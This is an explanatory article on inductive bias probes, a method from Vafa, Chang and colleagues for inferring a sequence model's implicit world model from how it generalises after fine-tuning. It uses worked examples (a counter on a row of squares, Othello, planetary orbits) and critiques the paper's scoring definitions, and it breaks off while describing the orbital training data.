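# Inductive Bias Probes: Inferring a Model's World Model from How It Adapts

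## Why accurate prediction does not settle what a model has learned

An inductive bias probe tests what a trained sequence model has learned about the process behind its data. The tester separately adapts the model to many small new tasks, collects its predictions on inputs outside those tasks, and works out which account of the world fits those predictions. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. In its best-known result, a network predicted the positions of planets with an R² above 0.9999 (the share of variation that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers trained the same network further to predict gravitational force, its predictions implied laws of gravity that look nothing like Newton's.

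### Sequence models, states and world models

A sequence model is a neural network that predicts the next item, or token, in a sequence from the tokens before it. Tokens may be pieces of words, moves in a board game or the coordinates of a planet. Most current sequence models are transformers, the architecture behind large language models, though some are recurrent networks, an older design. Developers first pretrain the network, which means running it over a very large collection of sequences and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives more probability to the token that came next.

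A user can adapt a pretrained model to a new task in two ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on the new task, usually with little data, and changes the weights. In-context (or few-shot) adaptation leaves the weights unchanged; the user puts worked examples in the prompt, and the model continues from them. A broadly pretrained model that can be adapted in either way is called a foundation model. Vafa, Chang and colleagues use a more exact definition, which their whole method depends on. They define a foundation model as a procedure that takes a small dataset D of inputs and outputs and returns a prediction function, which gives an answer for every input, including those not in D.

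A simple example of a world that produces sequences is a counter on a row of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. The counter starts on square 1, and at each turn it moves right (R), moves left (L) or stays put (S); it cannot leave the row. A sequence model receives only the letters. The sequences R, R, L and S, S, R both leave the counter on square 2. Everything that can happen afterwards is the same in both cases, because the square alone determines which moves are possible. Variables that determine what can happen next in this way make up the state.

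A world model here means a set of states and a rule that assigns each input sequence to one of them. For the counter, the states are the five squares, and the rule assigns both R, R, L and S, S, R to square 2. The network only has to group sequences by the square they lead to, and doesn't need an internal picture of the row.

A planet circling a star has a richer state, consisting of the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. The American Mathematical Society's *Celestial Mechanics on a Graphing Calculator* explains that this state determines all later motion under Newton's laws. A sequence model that receives only positions at regular intervals must infer the masses and velocity from them. Two successive positions give a velocity, and the bend in the path gives the pull of the star.

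### Kepler and Newton on the same orbit

Johannes Kepler's *Astronomia Nova* of 1609 contains the first two of his laws of planetary motion. As NASA summarises them, a planet moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and the line from planet to Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. These laws are enough to predict where a planet will be, by fitting an ellipse to its positions so far, measuring how fast it sweeps out area, and continuing along the curve.

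Isaac Newton's account starts from the pull of the star. At distance r from a star of mass M, a planet accelerates towards the star at

a = GM/r²,

where G is the gravitational constant. To predict, compute the acceleration at the present position, move the planet forward by a short step, and repeat. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, put the contrast in terms of what a sequence model would have to do: a Keplerian model draws on all the past points, while a Newtonian one needs only the present position and the one before it.

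A numerical example shows how close the two come. In units where GM = 1, the planet moves at speed 1 in a circle of radius 1 around a star at (0, 0), and we record its position every 0.2 units of time. The last two recorded positions are (0.98007, −0.19867) and (1, 0).

- Kepler's route: the ellipse is a circle, and equal areas mean 0.2 radians per step, so the next position is (cos 0.2, sin 0.2) = (0.98007, 0.19867).
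- Newton's route: the acceleration is 1, pointing at the star, so a = (−1, 0). The stepping rule is twice the present position, minus the previous one, plus a times the square of the time step. The horizontal coordinate comes to 2 − 0.98007 − 0.04 = 0.97993, and the vertical one to 0.19867.

The forecasts differ by 0.00013, and a finer step would shrink the difference further. Someone who scored only the forecasts could not tell which method produced them. The data in the planetary experiment are an example. According to their appendix, Vafa, Chang and colleagues generated each training orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time, although they hoped to find Newton's account in the network.

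Newton's law gives the force between star and planet, and Kepler's ellipse does not. The force is GMm/r², where m is the planet's mass. In the units above, the force on a planet of mass 0.001 is 0.001 at distance 1 and a quarter of that at distance 2. Differentiating Kepler's path twice gives the planet's acceleration, but turning that into a force takes a further law and a mass, and the geometry contains neither. Newton's formulas also apply to cannonballs and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't cover. Keyon Vafa made the same comparison in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), saying that both men had models that worked on one task, and "what Newton offered was ideas that were able to generalize to new tasks."

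### Why every learner must favour some functions

A network that forecasts orbits very accurately may have learned something like Newton's account, something like Kepler's, or a patchwork that resembles neither. A new task could distinguish between these possibilities. But a small dataset for that task never determines the answers for inputs outside the dataset, and here the method relies on a result from learning theory.

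Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved what people now call a no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms there are as many possible targets on which the first does better on unseen inputs as targets on which the second does. (The result holds for the simplest way of scoring, one point for a wrong answer and none for a right one, and for some others like it.)

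*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. Someone has tasted six of them and recorded which were tasty, so there are four possible ways to label the other two. Whatever labels a learner predicts for those two, it gets both right under one of the four labelings, exactly one right under two, and both wrong under the last. Averaged over the four labelings, every learner has an error of one half.

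The theorem's use of an average is its weak point if it is read as saying that all learners are equally good. Giving every labelling the same weight amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about new ones, which would make learning impossible. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that nobody has justified this assumption, and they note that Wolpert himself denied that algorithms are equal in practice. Their criticism still leaves the more modest claim that for any rule that maps data to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly while another rule does well. Every such rule therefore has an inductive bias, a tendency to pick some functions over others when many fit the data.

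The probe relies only on the modest claim. A pretrained network with a fixed fine-tuning recipe is such a rule, because it takes a small dataset and returns a prediction function. It must therefore have an inductive bias, which pretraining helped shape.

Suppose the new task is to label sequences of the counter's moves 0 or 1, and there are two training examples: R has label 1, and R, R has label 0. The learner must then label R, R, L. A learner that goes by the final square answers 1, because R, R, L ends on square 2, as R does. A learner that goes by the number of R's answers 0, because R, R, L has two, as R, R does. Both fit the training data perfectly and differ only in their answers for the third sequence.

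Seen this way, a world model allows only functions that give each state a single value. This toy example has 13 legal sequences of exactly three moves, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 ways to label them with 0 or 1. The sequences end on only four different squares, so just 2⁴ = 16 of those labellings give the same label to all sequences that end on the same square. A learner biased towards those 16 could infer all 13 labels from four examples, one for each final square. Vafa, Chang and colleagues conclude that a foundation model that has learned a given world model should have an inductive bias towards the functions that the world model allows.

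### Earlier tests

The simplest earlier test for world models came from work on board games, in which Toshniwal and colleagues trained transformers on chess transcripts and Li and colleagues did the same with Othello. Researchers give the model the opening of a game and check whether the move it rates most probable is legal. If the model nearly always picks a legal move, it has presumably kept track of the board.

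A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without having learned the rules. On the five squares, a model that always answered S would score 100%, because staying put is always legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, using a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop disks into seven columns until the whole grid is full. An imaginary model gives each column a probability of one seventh at every turn, so its predictions carry no information about the board. On a grid 1,000 rows high, it still offers a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. The same paper proves that a model has completely recovered the rules if its next-token predictions are exactly right at every state and for every token, but this theorem does not apply to a model whose predictions are only nearly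 right.

Their remedy looks further ahead than one move. It draws on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about finite automata (systems with finitely many states and fixed rules for passing between them). In an automaton without redundant states, any two different states differ in some continuation that is legal from one and illegal from the other. Squares 2 and 4 allow the same single moves: left, right, stay. But L, L is legal from 4 and illegal from 2, so two moves are enough to separate them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues collect the shortest such separating continuations, call the collection the boundary between two states, and compare the true boundary with the one that the model's outputs imply. They do this for two kinds of pair:

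- Compression: two sequences that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations. The score, a precision, is 1 for a pair when the model's outputs separate them by nothing and 0 when they do.
- Distinction: two sequences that lead to different states should differ at the true boundary. Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that also separate the pair in the model's outputs; precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that truly separate.

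They ran the tests on transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, whose street graph has 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on a map with perturbed distances, and one from random walks. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Linear probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
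|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models are nearly perfect on the legal-move test, and the first found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips. Yet for about 90% of pairs of routes leading to the same state, the first model allowed different continuations after each route. The random-walk model distinguished different states very well, but it still failed to recognize that two routes led to the same state in half of such pairs. These failures made the models less reliable when their routes were disrupted. When the researchers replaced 1% of the first model's turns with random legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk model, which scored better on the state tests,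 still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced 75% of its turns.

In Othello, a transformer trained on championship games did badly on both compression and distinction, while one trained on synthetic games did well on both. This difference did not show up in the older tests. Language models showed a similar gap on small seating puzzles. GPT-4, for example, solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression.

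These tests have two limits. They apply to finite automata, as the paper acknowledges, so they do not cover a planet, whose position and velocity are continuous. They also examine a fixed model on its pretraining task. A good score means that the model's continuations are consistent with the state, but it does not show how the model would use the state in tasks other than continuation, and people adapt foundation models to such tasks.

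The remaining column in the table comes from a different kind of test, which looks inside the network. A linear probe is a linear map trained to read some quantity, here the present intersection, off the network's frozen internal activations. In the taxi results, the intersection was readable more than 90% of the time even in models that failed the compression test badly. A quantity can be present in the activations without governing what the model does, and when several different groupings of the inputs are all readable, the linear probe can't show which one the model uses. The result also depends on how the researcher represents the state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues cite work by Nanda and colleagues on Othello, in which linear probes gave different results for the board as it stands and for a version that swaps the colours according to whose turn it is, though the two are equivalent for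 the game. Researchers still dispute whether behaviour after fine-tuning is better evidence than linear probes.

The inductive bias probe tests how a model adapts to new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues assign random labels to a small set of inputs, with each label depending only on the input's postulated state. They adapt the model to this synthetic task, record its predictions on other inputs, and then repeat the process from the pretrained model with new labels. No single prediction is right or wrong, since many labellings of the unseen inputs would be consistent with the few examples. For worlds with finitely many states, two scores called R-IB and D-IB measure whether the model tends to give the same prediction to inputs that share a state and different predictions to inputs that do not. The probe therefore tests whether the model, given a few examples of a new task, extrapolates like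 a learner that relies only on the state. Testing whether the model predicts a planet's next position, or whether the planet's state can be decoded from its activations, does not measure this.

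## Scoring a model when the world has a finite number of states

The probe is simplest when every new task has a yes/no answer and the postulated world has finitely many states, as with the counter on its row of squares. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested the probe on the same kind of row, which they call a lattice, with two to five squares. Their other finite test case was the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board.

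### The procedure, step by step

Write φ(x) for the state that the postulated world model assigns to an input sequence x. On the row of five squares, φ(R, R, L) is square 2. To probe a pretrained model on this row, an analyst works as follows:

1. Postulate the state map φ. Here it is the square on which a sequence ends.
2. Toss a fair coin for each square to give it a label, 0 or 1. Five squares allow 2⁵ = 32 labellings; one of them gives 1 to squares 1 and 4 and 0 to the rest.
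3. Draw 100 sequences at random and give each one the label of its final square. These 100 labelled sequences are the synthetic task, the dataset D.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on D. This yields a prediction function m_D, which returns 0 or 1 for any sequence.
5. Run m_D on a fixed collection of held-out sequences and record its answers.
6. Go back to step 2 with new coin tosses and a new copy of the pretrained model, until there are 100 datasets and 100 fine-tuned models.
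7. Draw 2,000 of the held-out inputs, sort all pairs of them by whether they share a square, and count how often the two predictions in a pair agree.

The held-out inputs for the row come from 1,000 random sequences of 100 legal moves. Each prefix of a sequence is also an input, because the counter is on some square after every move, so there are 100,000 inputs in total. The analyst draws 2,000 of them, which form 1,999,000 pairs. In about a fifth of these pairs, both inputs leave the counter on the same square.

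On the row, the analyst could mark held-out predictions as right or wrong, because 100 examples almost always include every square and so determine every label. In Othello, 100 examples can leave the labels of many boards undetermined. Comparing pairs of predictions works in both cases, since the analyst only has to know which inputs share a state.

A single dataset would not be enough, because the coin gives two different squares the same label half of the time. When it does, a model that doesn't distinguish those squares makes the same predictions as one that does. Over 100 datasets, the two labels will differ about 50 times, and in those cases the two models will make different predictions.

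### The two scores

Let 1(y, y′) equal 1 when y and y′ are the same and 0 when they differ. The inductive bias towards respecting state is

R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(X), m_D(X′)) | φ(X) = φ(X′) ].

Here E is an average over datasets D and over pairs of held-out inputs X and X′, and the condition after the bar limits the average to pairs in the same state. R-IB is therefore the share of same-state pairs that receive the same prediction. The inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

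D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(X), m_D(X′)) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ],

which is the share of different-state pairs that receive different predictions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues liken the two scores to precision and recall, because a model can buy a high value of one at the expense of the other.

An example small enough to do by hand shows how. A world has two states, P and Q, and there are four held-out inputs: a and b lead to P, while c and d lead to Q. The learner has already seen labelled examples of both states. With two states there are four labellings, all equally likely, and a learner that uses the state makes these predictions:

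| Label of P | Label of Q | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The same-state pairs are a–b and c–d. Over four labellings, they give eight comparisons, and the predictions agree in all eight, so R-IB is 1. The different-state pairs are a–c, a–d, b–c and b–d, which give 16 comparisons. The predictions agree in eight of them, all in the top and bottom rows, so D-IB is 1 − 8/16 = 0.5.

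So a perfect learner gives P and Q the same answer half of the time, because it reproduces the results of two fair coin flips, which match half of the time. Under the formula as written, its D-IB is 0.5.

Now compare it with some worse learners.

A learner that answers 0 whatever the data agrees with itself on every pair. Its R-IB is 1 and its D-IB is 0.

A learner that chooses each input's output by a separate coin toss gives matching outputs, on average, for half of the pairs that share a state and half of the pairs that don't. Both of its scores are therefore 0.5, and its D-IB equals that of the perfect learner.

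A learner that merges P and Q gives all four inputs the label it saw for P. Its answers change with the data, unlike those of the learner that always answers 0, but they are all the same within any one labelling, so it also has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0. In the two labellings where P and Q differ, it gets every training example from Q wrong. The scores don't account for training errors, so an analyst has to check separately whether the model fitted the task.

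A learner that systematically follows a rule other than the postulated world model is easy to mistake for one that guesses at random. Suppose a and c end with the move R, b and d end with L, and the learner bases its outputs only on the last move, in effect tossing one coin for each ending. The same-state pairs a–b and c–d then agree half of the time, so R-IB is 0.5, as for random guessing. Among the different-state pairs, a–c and b–d always agree and the other two agree half of the time, so the average agreement is 0.75 and D-IB is 0.25.

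### Rescaling, and a contradiction in the paper

These raw scores are awkward to read because a perfect result is 1 on one and 0.5 on the other. Vafa, Chang and colleagues rescale them, but describe the new scale in two incompatible ways. According to the caption of their main results table, 1 is perfect performance and 0 is equivalent to a noninformative model. According to the appendix, 0 is perfect accuracy and 1 is random guessing, although they add in the same sentence that large values of both scores indicate a stronger bias towards the state.

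The caption's version must be the correct one. The column headings have upward arrows, meaning that higher is better, and the appendix's description is impossible to carry out for D-IB. The learner that uses the state and the one that tosses coins both have a raw D-IB of 0.5, so no rescaling of that number can put them at opposite ends of the scale.

The paper does not print the rescaling formula. The simplest one that fits the caption is

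rescaled R-IB = 2 × R-IB − 1,

rescaled D-IB = 2 × D-IB.

This formula is an inference, but the published values cannot be raw scores. On the five-square row, one network has an R-IB of 0.244 and another has a D-IB of 0.921. If a share p of the inputs in a state receive the answer 1, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 0.5, so a raw R-IB cannot be 0.244. A raw D-IB of 0.921 is also impossible. With five equally common squares, a model separates them best by answering 1 on two squares and 0 on three, so that six of the ten pairs of squares differ, for a score of 0.6. (The random walk visits the two end squares less often, which raises the maximum to about 0.63.) Under the inferred formula, the published values mean that the first network gave the same answer to 62% of same-state pairs, and the second gave the same answer to 54% of different-state pairs.

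The five learners then come out like this:

| Learner | Raw R-IB | Raw D-IB | Rescaled R-IB | Rescaled D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the state | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Merges the two states | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes by the last move | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

Random guessing produces a rescaled R-IB of 0, and always giving the same answer produces a rescaled D-IB of 0. A D-IB near 1 is therefore no achievement for a model whose R-IB is near 0, because random guessing produces the same pair of scores.

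The rescaled D-IB can also exceed 1, because a score of 1 means that the model's answers for different states disagree as often as the coin flips do. In the two-state world, a learner that always gave P and Q opposite answers would score 2, although it would be wrong about half of the labellings.

Partial failures get scores in between. For example, a learner might merge two of three equally common states and keep the third apart. Its predictions always agree for pairs of inputs from the two merged states and agree half of the time for the other two kinds of different-state pair, so they agree for two thirds of all different-state pairs. The rescaled D-IB is 0.67 and the R-IB is still 1.

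### Only the grouping of inputs matters

Both formulas use the state map only to check whether φ(X) equals φ(X′). Renaming the squares A to E, numbering them from the right, or describing each by its distances from the two ends doesn't change which sequences end in the same state. The coin tosses therefore produce the same kinds of dataset, and the fine-tuned models and scores don't change. The same is true of any redescription that neither merges two states nor splits one.

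Linear probes lack this property, so they give different results for the two versions of the Othello board. Nanda recounts in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that researchers could at first recover the board from the network's activations only with non-linear probes. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* explains that the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, whereas the earlier researchers had looked for black or white.

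R-IB and D-IB give the same scores whether the board is described as black and white or as mine and yours. The number of discs on the board determines whose turn it is, except in games where a player has had to pass, so each description can be worked out from the other. Two move sequences that lead to the same board under one description therefore also do so under the other.

The scores measure only how a network generalises after fine-tuning. An analyst cannot tell from them in what form the network stores the state, or whether it stores the state anywhere in particular.

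### What the analyst has to supply

To run the probe, an analyst has to choose a state map, a distribution of synthetic tasks, and a distribution of inputs. Each choice can change the result for the same model.

A wrong state map can lower the score of a model that tracks the counter's square perfectly. Suppose an analyst believes that it also matters whether the number of moves so far is even or odd, when this has no effect on what the counter can do. The analyst would postulate ten states, one for each combination of square and parity. The model ignores parity, so it merges the ten states into five pairs. Of the 45 possible pairs of different states, the model's predictions always agree for five and agree half of the time for the other 40. If the ten states are equally common, the rescaled D-IB is 0.89.

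An analyst can also postulate too few states. Suppose the map has only two, "on square 1" and "anywhere else". Every synthetic task then gives squares 2 to 5 the same label. A model that tracks all five squares and has an example of each scores 1 on both measures, and so does a model that tracks only whether the counter is on square 1. A perfect score is evidence that the model makes the postulated distinctions, but it doesn't show whether the model makes finer ones.

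The distribution of tasks matters because the rescaling assumes that each state is equally likely to be labeled 0 or 1. If the analyst gave each state the label 1 with probability 0.9, a learner that used the state perfectly would give two different states the same answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Its rescaled D-IB would drop from 1 to 0.36 even though the learner had not changed.

Small datasets have a similar effect when there are many states. Suppose a learner uses the state faithfully but answers 0 for any state it has no example of. If a dataset leaves half of the states without examples, both states lack examples in a quarter of the pairs of different states, and the learner's answers for those pairs always agree. The remaining pairs agree half of the time, so 62.5% agree overall, and the default answer lowers the rescaled D-IB from 1 to 0.75. Vafa, Chang and colleagues varied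 the number of examples and the length of fine-tuning in Othello, and both changed the scores.

Assigning outputs by coin toss makes every function of the state equally likely, including functions no user of the model would want, such as one that is 1 on an arbitrary set of Othello boards. The advantage is that the analyst doesn't have to guess which tasks will matter. But a model could score poorly on arbitrary functions of the board and still do well on sensible ones, such as which player has more discs, so the researchers also tested transfer to tasks of that kind.

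The score also depends on which sequences the analyst chooses. The first section described a learner that labels a sequence by how many R's it contains. If no sequence contained an L, the final square would always be one more than the number of R's, and this learner would score the same as one that labels by the final square. To tell the two apart, the analyst has to include sequences such as "R, R, L" and "R", which end on the same square but contain different numbers of R's.

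### Reordered openings in Othello

Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran into this problem with Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The model's input is the list of squares played. Two games that reach the same board have filled the same squares, so their lists are reorderings of each other. But reordering a list can lead to a different board, because the order of play determines who takes each square and which discs turn over.

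A random sample of game transcripts, however, will almost never contain two orderings of the same moves that end on different boards. A learner that only checked whether two move lists contained the same squares would therefore appear to track the board.

The researchers therefore changed the inputs. They constructed all legal ten-move Othello openings, picked a random board that many of them reach, and used every legal reordering of the moves leading to it. This gave 210 openings, or 2,100 inputs counting each prefix as an input. All the complete openings contain the same squares, so a learner that only detects permutations cannot tell their final boards apart, which worsens its D-IB when the boards differ.

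The reordering looks like a weaker precaution than the researchers suggest. According to the appendix, they drew 2,000 of the 2,100 inputs and compared all pairs in different states. Each length from one move to ten accounts for 210 of the inputs, so about nine pairs in ten differ in length, and boards with different numbers of discs are always different boards. A learner that only counted the moves, and in effect tossed one coin per length to choose its output, would have an R-IB of 1 and a rescaled D-IB of at least 0.9. The reordering removes the shortcut for openings of equal length, but a learner can still use a cruder one, the number of moves. Comparing only inputs of the same length would remove that one too.

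Short inputs also distort the score, though less. Othello has only four legal first moves, so the 210 one-move inputs contain at most four different sequences. Unless the researchers removed the repeats, many same-state pairs consist of one sequence paired with itself, and any fine-tuned network gives the same output for both copies. Both effects make a model look better than it is. They did not produce a false pass in the Othello experiment, where the pretrained networks all scored well short of the move-counting learner on both measures.

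### A world model named in advance

Scoring a model this way requires the analyst to start with a candidate world model, as did the earlier compression and distinction tests of Vafa, Chen and colleagues. In the 2025 paper, the researchers list this as a limitation for anyone searching for the exact representation a model uses. A low score is evidence against the candidate but doesn't identify another.

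An analyst can try several candidates and compare their scores. Vafa, Chang and colleagues did this on a small scale with next-token coarsening, which groups together all states that allow the same legal next moves, and they call for methods that would construct the implicit world model automatically. The row of squares illustrates why such methods are needed. Five squares can be grouped in 52 ways, so testing every grouping with 100 fine-tuning runs each would take 5,200 runs. Ten squares can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Testing every grouping would still not identify the learner that counts R's, because it gives different answers to sequences that end on the same square, and no grouping of squares can describe that.

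## Scoring a model when states are continuous, and the result for planetary orbits

R-IB and D-IB sort pairs of inputs by whether they share a state. That works for five squares or a finite set of Othello boards, but a planet's position and velocity vary continuously, so two sequences almost never leave a planet in exactly the same state. Nearly every pair would count as "different", however close the two states were. Vafa, Chang and colleagues therefore define a more general score, which compares how far apart two predictions are with how far apart they should be, given the two states.

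### Admissible functions

Coin-toss labels also fail when states are continuous. If each possible position of a planet had its own coin toss, even a learner with perfect access to the state could see 100 labelled positions and still only guess the label of any other. The analyst therefore has to limit the synthetic tasks to functions that relate the labels of different states to each other.

G is the set of admissible functions, each of which takes a state and returns an output. A dataset is consistent with the world model if a single g in G gives y = g(φ(x)) for every example. Vafa, Chang and colleagues mention K-Lipschitz functions as one possible choice of G. The outputs of such a function for two states differ by at most K times the distance between the states, so with K = 2, states 0.1 apart have outputs at most 0.2 apart.

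For the planets, the paper uses linear functions of the state as tasks. Each task multiplies the components of the state by fixed weights and adds the results. One task might be 0.5 times the horizontal position, minus 1.2 times the vertical velocity, plus terms for the other components.

This set does not include Newton's law of gravitation, because force depends on the product of the masses divided by the squared distance between them. The probe therefore tests whether a model extrapolates from the quantities in Newton's account, and a separate experiment tests whether it can produce the right force.

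### Extrapolative predictability

As before, the analyst fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each synthetic dataset D, and every copy makes a prediction for every held-out input. Extrapolative predictability measures how well someone could guess the predictions on an input x′ from the predictions on another input x:

I(x, x′) = −min over h in H of E[ ℓ( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) ) ].

E is the average over datasets, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong guess, and H is a family of rules for guessing one prediction from the other. The formula uses the best rule in H, and the minus sign makes better guesses score higher.

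The value of I depends on which rules H contains. Suppose that over three datasets a model predicts 1, −2 and 3 for x, and 2, −4 and 6 for x′. If H contains only the identity rule, h(y) = y, the guesses miss by 1, 2 and 3, the mean squared miss is 4.67, and I is −4.67. If H also contains multiplication by a constant, the rule h(y) = 2y gives exact guesses and I is 0. Under linear tasks, a planet at (2, 0) and one at (4, 0) would produce this pattern if the rest of their state were zero, and the two states would be equivalent under the larger family. For the planets, Vafa, Chang and colleagues used only the identity rule with squared loss, so I is minus the mean squared difference between the model's predictions for the two states.

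This definition does not match how the paper uses it. Squared differences are never negative, so the minus sign means that I is never positive, and it is 0 only if the two predictions agree on every dataset. But the paper defines its curve over a grid of values that starts at 0 and goes up, so only pairs with perfect agreement would fall on the grid. According to the appendix, the researchers actually computed distances between predictions, which are 0 for identical predictions and positive otherwise. Dropping the minus sign fixes the definition.

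### The oracle and the calibration curve

Even a learner that uses the state perfectly should make different predictions for different states, and the analyst needs to know how different. A comparison learner, the oracle, supplies the standard. It receives the true state φ(x) in place of the sequence, and it picks the admissible function that fits the dataset best:

m*_D = the g in G with the smallest average of ℓ( g(φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) over D.

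The analyst computes extrapolative predictability for the oracle too, and writes it I*. The model's inductive bias towards the world model is then

IB(a, b) = E[ I(X, X′) | a ≤ I*(X, X′) ≤ b ].

It is the model's average value over all pairs of held-out inputs for which the oracle's value lies between a and b. Repeating this for successive intervals gives a curve. Vafa, Chang and colleagues compare it to a calibration curve, which can be used to check whether it rained on 30% of the days when a weather forecaster announced a 30% chance of rain. If the model extrapolates like the oracle, the two values match in every interval, and the curve follows the 45-degree line.

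R-IB and D-IB are a special case with only two intervals. In this case, outputs are 0 or 1, every function of the state is admissible, and a disagreement subtracts one point. The oracle's value is then 0 for two inputs in the same state and −0.5 for two inputs in different states, provided the oracle has examples of both. The model's average is R-IB − 1 for same-state pairs and −D-IB for different-state pairs.

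### Why the oracle's predictions measure distance between states

In a linear task, a state s with d components has the label w·s = w₁s₁ + … + w_ds_d. Each task draws its d weights independently from a standard normal distribution. The labels contain no noise, so a dataset with d linearly independent states determines the weights exactly, and the oracle then predicts w·s for every state.

Take two states s and s′ and write δ = s − s′ for their difference. The oracle's two predictions differ by

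w·s − w·s′ = w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d.

Square this and average over tasks. Products of two different weights average to 0, and the square of each weight averages to 1, so

E[ (w·s − w·s′)² ] = δ₁² + … + δ_d² = |s − s′|².

The mean squared difference between the oracle's predictions equals the squared distance between the states. If the weights had variance σ², it would be σ² times the squared distance.

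For example, suppose the two states differ by (3, 4), so they are 5 apart, and each weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the weights again have variance 1. The four possible pairs of weights give differences of 7, −1, 1 and −7. Their squares are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25, or 5².

As with the coin tosses, a single task is not enough to measure the distance between the two states. The weights (4, −3), for example, give them the same label. Averaging the label differences over many tasks recovers the distance, so the probe compares distances between a model's predictions with distances between states. Averaging absolute differences works about as well as averaging squared differences and taking the root, because with normal weights the mean absolute difference is also proportional to the distance (about 0.8 times as large).

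### What different learners would produce

Suppose the state has two independent components, u and v. The table gives the root-mean-square difference between predictions for each of four pairs of inputs. The headings show how far apart each pair is in u and v.

| Learner | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Uses u and ignores v | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
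| Uses both, with predictions half the right size | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Random noise with standard deviation 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Always gives the same answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner with half-size predictions uses the state correctly and puts all the pairs in the right order, but its curve is far from the 45-degree line. Fine-tuning can produce this kind of error, since a network with little training on a new task tends to make predictions too close to the average. An analyst who saw only that the curve was off the line could not tell whether the learner needed more training or had the wrong world model.

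A model may combine several of these faults. If its predictions are the oracle's multiplied by a, plus independent noise with standard deviation τ, the mean squared difference between its predictions for states s and s′ is a²|s − s′|² + 2τ². With a = 0.5 and τ = 1, states at distances 0, 1, 2 and 4 give root-mean-square differences of 1.41, 1.50, 1.73 and 2.45. The predictions differ too much for similar states and too little for distant ones, even though the model uses the state.

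A curve on the line is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each point is an average. In an interval where the oracle's distance is 2, a model whose predictions are 0 apart for half of the pairs and 4 apart for the other half would average 2, so its point would fall on the line.

### Equivalent descriptions no longer give equal scores

R-IB and D-IB don't change when the analyst describes the states differently, which is an advantage over linear probes. This advantage doesn't extend to continuous states, where the result depends on distances and on which functions are admissible.

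An analyst could describe a planet's state by its distance r from its star or by 1/r, which carries the same information. For planets at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the second and third are farther apart than the first and second when measured in r (2 against 1), but closer together when measured in 1/r (0.25 against 0.5). A linear function of r is not a linear function of 1/r, so the choice would also change the tasks and the oracle with which the model is compared.

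The same difficulty affects the contrast between Kepler and Newton. If the star's mass and the direction of travel are known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse's size, shape and orientation and its place on the ellipse, and vice versa. A network that extrapolated linearly in the dimensions of the ellipse would have all the information in the Newtonian state and still score badly against an oracle that is linear in position and velocity.

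### The orbital model

Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained their network entirely on simulated solar systems, each with one star and one to ten planets. They drew the star's mass uniformly from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's. The planets' masses ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ solar masses, with each factor of ten equally likely. Each orbit's semi-major axis, which is half its longest diameter, was between 0.3 and 42 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun. The eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a long ellipse, came from a distribution fitted to known planets around other stars, with a mean of about 0.22. The researchers ignored the planets' gravitational pull on one another because the planets are much lighter than the star.

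Each sequence describes one system and contains 1,000 positions. If there are K planets, the first K entries are their positions at the first moment, the next K are their positions one step later, and so on. A step is one week in half of the sequences and six months in the other half, and a special token at the start indicates which. With ten planets, a sequence covers about 100 moments, which is under two years at weekly steps. A planet 42 AU from a star like the Sun takes about 270 years to complete an orbit, so such a sequence includes only a short arc of its ellipse.

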